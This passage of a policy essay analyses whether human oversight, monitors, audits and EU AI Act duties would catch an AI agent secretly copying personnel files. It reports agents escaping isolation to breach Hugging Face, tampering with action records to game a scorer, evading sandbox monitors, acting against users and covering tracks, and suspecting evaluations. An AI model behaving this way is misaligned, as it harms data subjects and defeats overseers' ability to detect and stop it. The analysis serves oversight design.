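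Real agents have done comparable things. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In May 2026 it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including attempts to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

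### Five conditions

Someone can catch the copying before it does lasting harm only if five conditions hold:

1. The duty covers the place where the model runs. A rule about hiring decisions may not apply to what the agent does in the company's file store.
2. Someone sees the action itself, or a trace of it that the model didn't write. The agent's summary doesn't count, but a network log does if the agent can't edit it.
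3. That person can recognise the action as wrong. A transfer of 15 gigabytes to external storage could be theft or a routine backup.
4. There is time to act before the harm is irreversible. A connection of one gigabit per second moves 15 gigabytes in two minutes, and afterwards the company may never get every copy back.
5. The person can stop it, for example by cutting off the agent's access at 2 a.m. without waking a manager for permission.

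Apart from coverage, these conditions apply the four questions about people, authority, information and time to one incident. The employer would catch the copying only if all five conditions held. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, that would happen only about 33% of the time.

### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they may review a plan more carefully than a permission request that follows many others. Anthropic's *How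 we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention over repeated requests "approval fatigue".

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that reviews each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

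The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Using both together would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a prepared environment, and people might take more care with their own company's data. But the command in the experiment was obviously dangerous, while a misbehaving model's request could look like ordinary work.

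Data from real use suggests the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

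### What monitors can still see

A company can also use a monitor, which is software, often another AI model, that watches an agent and raises an alarm or blocks an action. The monitor can read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, because the agent may write down what it intends before it acts.

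The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

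One sign is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing its work. The best model in AISI's earlier tests could solve only six-minute problems this way. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

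AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. Counting those refusals, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs. A newer model, identified only by a code name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

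The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Copying a folder takes neither complicated actions nor long reasoning, so the monitor's successes offer the employer little reassurance.

### Models that suspect a test

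A developer could test before release whether a model tends to take data, but the results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

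The written reasoning may not reveal every suspicion of being tested either. Developers describe a model's abilities and risks in a system card. In the one for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reported that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and "not always verbalized".

None of this proves that the models behave worse in ordinary use. A model might consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. But a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks, as it is when a doctor knows about a forced-error test. This matters most for duties that rely on testing before release, including the developer's risk assessments under the EU's Code of Practice.

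### What a 10% audit would find

The EDPS suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%. Suppose the employer audits a random 10% of the agent's logged actions. If 20 actions were bad, the chance of the sample including at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only one action was bad, such as a single transfer of all 3,000 files, the chance is 10%.

The auditor also has to recognise the bad action. If *s* is the share of actions in the sample, *r* is the chance of recognising a bad one and *k* is the number of bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)ᵏ. The table uses a 10% sample. The middle row assumes auditors recognise 40% of bad actions, about the rate at which people overrode wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The last row uses the rate from Anthropic's experiment.

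| Chance of recognising a bad action in the sample | Catching at least one of 20 | Catching a single decisive action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 10% |
| 40% | 56% | 4% |
| 13.6% | 24% | 1.4% |

Auditing more actions helps much more with repeated misbehaviour than with a single act. The employer would need to sample about 14% of the log to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 20 bad actions, but 95% of the log to have the same chance of including a single bad action.

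These figures also apply only if the auditor picks actions one by one. Many auditors would find it easier to pick whole sessions, because an isolated action is hard to interpret. If all 20 bad actions happened in one session, a 10% sample of sessions would have only a 10% chance of including any of them. An audit at the end of the month also can't stop a transfer that finished on the 3rd.

A targeted check would work better than a random sample. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions a day and 50 of them send data outside the company. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing a random 10% sample takes more than four hours, while reviewing all 50 transfers takes 25 minutes and is certain to include the theft. But the network has to record the transfers, because an agent that described its own actions could mislabel the theft.

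### How Article 14 applies to the agent

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal treatment depends on what it does and whom it affects. The employer's agent is high-risk because it screens job applicants, so Article 14 will apply to it once the postponed duties start. If it prepared sales reports instead, it would probably not be high-risk, even with access to the same personnel files.

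Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can't establish oversight of an agent by instruction alone. A model may have learned to avoid oversight from examples in its training data, or because training rewarded results that were easier to reach by avoiding it. The model might then avoid oversight even if its instructions clearly forbid that. They conclude that oversight has to include constraints outside the model, such as a file server that blocks the agent from opening personnel files.

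Under their analysis, reviewing an agent's actions afterwards isn't enough if an action is irreversible and the provider's risk assessment finds that this leaves an unacceptable risk. The system then needs to let people intervene while it runs, through measures such as a confirmation request before a high-impact action, an undo function where possible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. But this duty depends on the provider's own assessment, so a provider that never considered the theft of personnel files might not build in confirmation for external transfers.

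Even if it did, the employee on duty might click "approve" along with the other 97%. Nannini and colleagues suggest a design that could ease this pressure, in which the system holds the transfer and any steps that depend on it while the agent continues with everything else. An employee who knows that 30 interviews are still going ahead can take ten minutes to find out why the agent is trying to send files to an unfamiliar account.

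The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour gradually changes in use, perhaps because it stores memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such changes, because the provider can't show that the agent still behaves as it did during the provider's assessment. They recommend keeping dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Their argument follows quite naturally from the Act's wording, but it would exclude many agents from the market. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office hadn't published specific guidance on agents.

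Article 14 therefore gives the overseer the power to stop the agent and calls for the means to detect anomalies. The system's design and staffing determine whether anyone would see this transfer, recognise it as an anomaly and act within two minutes.

### The copied files under the other five views

If oversight means that a person must take part in each decision, a recruiter could read every application carefully and still not know about the copying. Article 22 of the GDPR and the rules in the UK and California cover decisions about people, and copying a file isn't one. The GDPR's other rules do apply. Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that a company remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data, but that responsibility doesn't give anyone a way to notice the theft.

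A right to human review afterwards helps even less. In Colorado, people can ask for a review after an adverse decision, but the 3,000 employees haven't received such a decision. They may not learn about the theft until their details appear for sale.

Limits set in advance could prevent the copying even if nobody notices the attempt. The US weapons directive doesn't cover hiring software, but an employer can apply the same approach by giving the agent access only to applications and calendars. This works only if the limit is technical. If the employer relies on an escalation condition, such as "ask before handling sensitive files", the agent has to recognise the condition and report it. Such a condition is least reliable when an agent's dispositions diverge from its instructions, which Baum and colleagues accept can happen.

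Oversight that an organisation defines for itself can be very good or very bad. Under Singapore's framework, the employer would restrict the agent's access, require approval for risky actions, and perhaps flag a transfer that was unusual for that agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover the same arrangement, or one in which an assistant reads the agent's own summaries once a quarter. In the second case, the auditor would find that the assistant had read every summary, including the one about the calendar backup.

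The model's developer is better placed to find a general tendency to take data, because it can run thousands of tests and may see similar cases at other customers. But it would struggle to recognise this theft, since it doesn't know which files the employer has allowed the agent to copy. Its reporting duties also begin after an incident, so they wouldn't stop a transfer that takes two minutes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

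### The same agent in its developer's laboratory

Suppose instead that the agent copies another company's data while the developer is testing it before release. Most of the duties don't apply, because no job applicant is involved and the agent isn't on the market. Articles 14 and 26 would apply only if the developer also put the agent to a high-risk use, such as screening its own applicants. That leaves mainly the developer's own procedures and technical limits, and the laws on frontier developers.

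OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, showing how the five conditions can fail in a laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to agents that escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they didn't run on these tests, so its own safeguards failed the first condition. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, said this was a large project for the agents, aimed at getting an automated scorer to accept their answers as legitimate.

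OpenAI also failed to recognise the problem in time. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't receive the alert that led to its investigation until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point, but it didn't know that it needed to.

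OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although a monitor usually looks better on an incident its designers have already studied. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is one of the few oversight rules anywhere with a time limit for stopping something, and it also covers what happens when people are unsure. But OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and could relax it.

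Outsiders depend heavily on what the company shows them. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, much more than the five samples per test that the EU's Code requires in a model report. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the records from May.

Government testers face the same problem. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its response, which included monitoring tests as they run and tightening limits on internet access. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but AISI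 isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The laws on developers apply in the laboratory, but mostly by requiring paperwork. An agent's theft of data during a test might not be reportable under California's SB 53 if it hurt nobody, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover such incidents. Neither law requires an official to be present during the test.

The table applies the five conditions to the stolen personnel files, and the last column moves the agent to the laboratory.

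| Duty | Covers the copying | Independent trace | Recognition | Time | Power to stop | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in each decision (GDPR Article 22, UK, California) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, as the reviewer can change only the hiring decision | Doesn't apply |
| Watching and stopping (Articles 14 and 26) | Meets for hiring, but not for sales reports | Depends on the design | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the risk assessment | Meets | Usually doesn't apply |
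| Review afterwards (Colorado) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Doesn't apply |
| Technical limits set in advance | Meets if the employer sets them | Not needed if the limit holds | Not needed if the limit holds | Meets, as the limit acts first | Meets if the agent can't get around it | Depends on the developer's isolation |
| The organisation's own procedure (NIST, ISO, Singapore) | Meets if the procedure includes the agent | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure | Meets under NIST and Singapore, optional under ISO | Depends on the developer's procedure |
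| Duties on the developer (EU Code, SB 53) | Partly, through the model's general risks | Partly | Weak, as the developer doesn't know the employer's permissions | Fails, as reports come later | Partly, by withdrawing the model | Partly, but mostly through the developer's own reports |

No duty in the table guarantees all five conditions in either place. Technical limits come closest because they depend less on someone seeing and recognising the theft, but most of the laws leave them to the company.

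### Automated monitoring under human direction

If a theft takes two minutes, only software is likely to stop it. A monitoring program could block any transfer of personnel files to an outside account until an employee decides whether to allow it.

Article 14 seems to permit the use of a monitor, as long as a person can still act on what it finds. Nannini and colleagues point out that, except for biometric matches, the type of oversight depends on the remaining risk. A monitor would probably satisfy Article 14 if it blocked actions under rules the employer had chosen, alerted a trained employee and let that employee stop the agent.

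Anthropic's automated check is partly designed this way. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. This closely resembles the case of the personnel files, except that Claude seems to have been trying to finish its task.

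The check isn't reliable enough to use alone. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with deliberately malicious actions, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A monitor built on a similar model could also share the agent's blind spots.

A company would also need records to show that people were really in charge. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log lacks the information needed to answer some of the most important legal questions. It might show that the agent sent a file at 02:14 and had permission to use the network. Establishing that protected data left the company also requires a record of what kind of data the file contained and that the destination was outside. Establishing that a person could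 have intervened requires a record of who had the authority to do so and how long they had.

Protecting a log from changes doesn't solve this, since an unaltered log may still lack the relevant fact. Janssen accepts that the AI Act doesn't require a particular format and that a record with all these details could still be false or incomplete. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings with richer records, but hasn't yet reported results. The basic argument doesn't depend on the experiment, because nobody can work out from a log something it doesn't contain.

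A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* points out that nobody can later reconstruct whether an action was still reversible when a person intervened, unless the system recorded it at the time. For the stolen files, a useful record would show that the monitor held the transfer at 02:14:05, alerted a named employee at 02:14:20 with the file type and destination, and kept the transfer on hold until the employee refused it at 02:21. If the record showed that the transfer had finished before the alert arrived, the employee's refusal would have come too late to stop it.

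People would still have to decide which files the agent needs, which actions the monitor should block at once and who may lift a block. They would also have to plant harmless violations to test the monitor, investigate what it finds and decide whether the agent can safely restart. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. The two work best together when the reviewer gets few enough alerts to take each one seriously. If the monitor raised 25 alerts a day and each took five minutes to review, one employee could handle them in about two hours.

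### Limiting access and keeping logs

Most of the employer's duties were written with faulty tools in mind, but some of the work they require also helps against a misbehaving model. Limiting access is the best example. Spain's data protection authority recommends that an agent shouldn't do all of the following without human oversight: process material from untrusted sources, access sensitive data, and act by itself in ways that affect people. Nannini and colleagues trace the rule to security engineers who wanted to stop outsiders from hijacking agents with hidden instructions.

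The employer's agent does all three. It reads CVs from strangers, can open personnel files and sends out rejections. It doesn't need the personnel files to sort applications, so the employer could remove that access and lose almost nothing. The agent then couldn't copy the files through its normal permissions, and the employer wouldn't need to know whether an attempt came from a malfunction, an instruction hidden in a CV or some aim of the agent's own.

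Limits also make misbehaviour easier to notice. If personnel files sit behind a separate login, for example, an agent has to do something unusual to reach them. In AISI's tests, the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. In a test based on the incident, OpenAI found that the normal instructions and software around its public models could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI's isolation failed in July, so a company takes a serious risk if it treats any single barrier as unbreakable.

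Ordinary logs and security alerts can also help catch a misbehaving model without anyone having to understand what it was thinking. OpenAI discovered its agents' activity through an alert about unusual use of credentials, which a security team would want whether the intruder was a person or a model. AISI also received a security alert when a model, trying to cheat on a test that was accidentally impossible, attempted to reach AISI's systems.

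The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs. Those logs can help the employer find out which files the agent took, warn the right people and cut off other agents with the same access. For this to work, the employer should store the logs where the agent can't change them. It should also keep network records for as long as the agent's logs, because a mismatch between them may be the first sign that the supposed calendar backup was something else.
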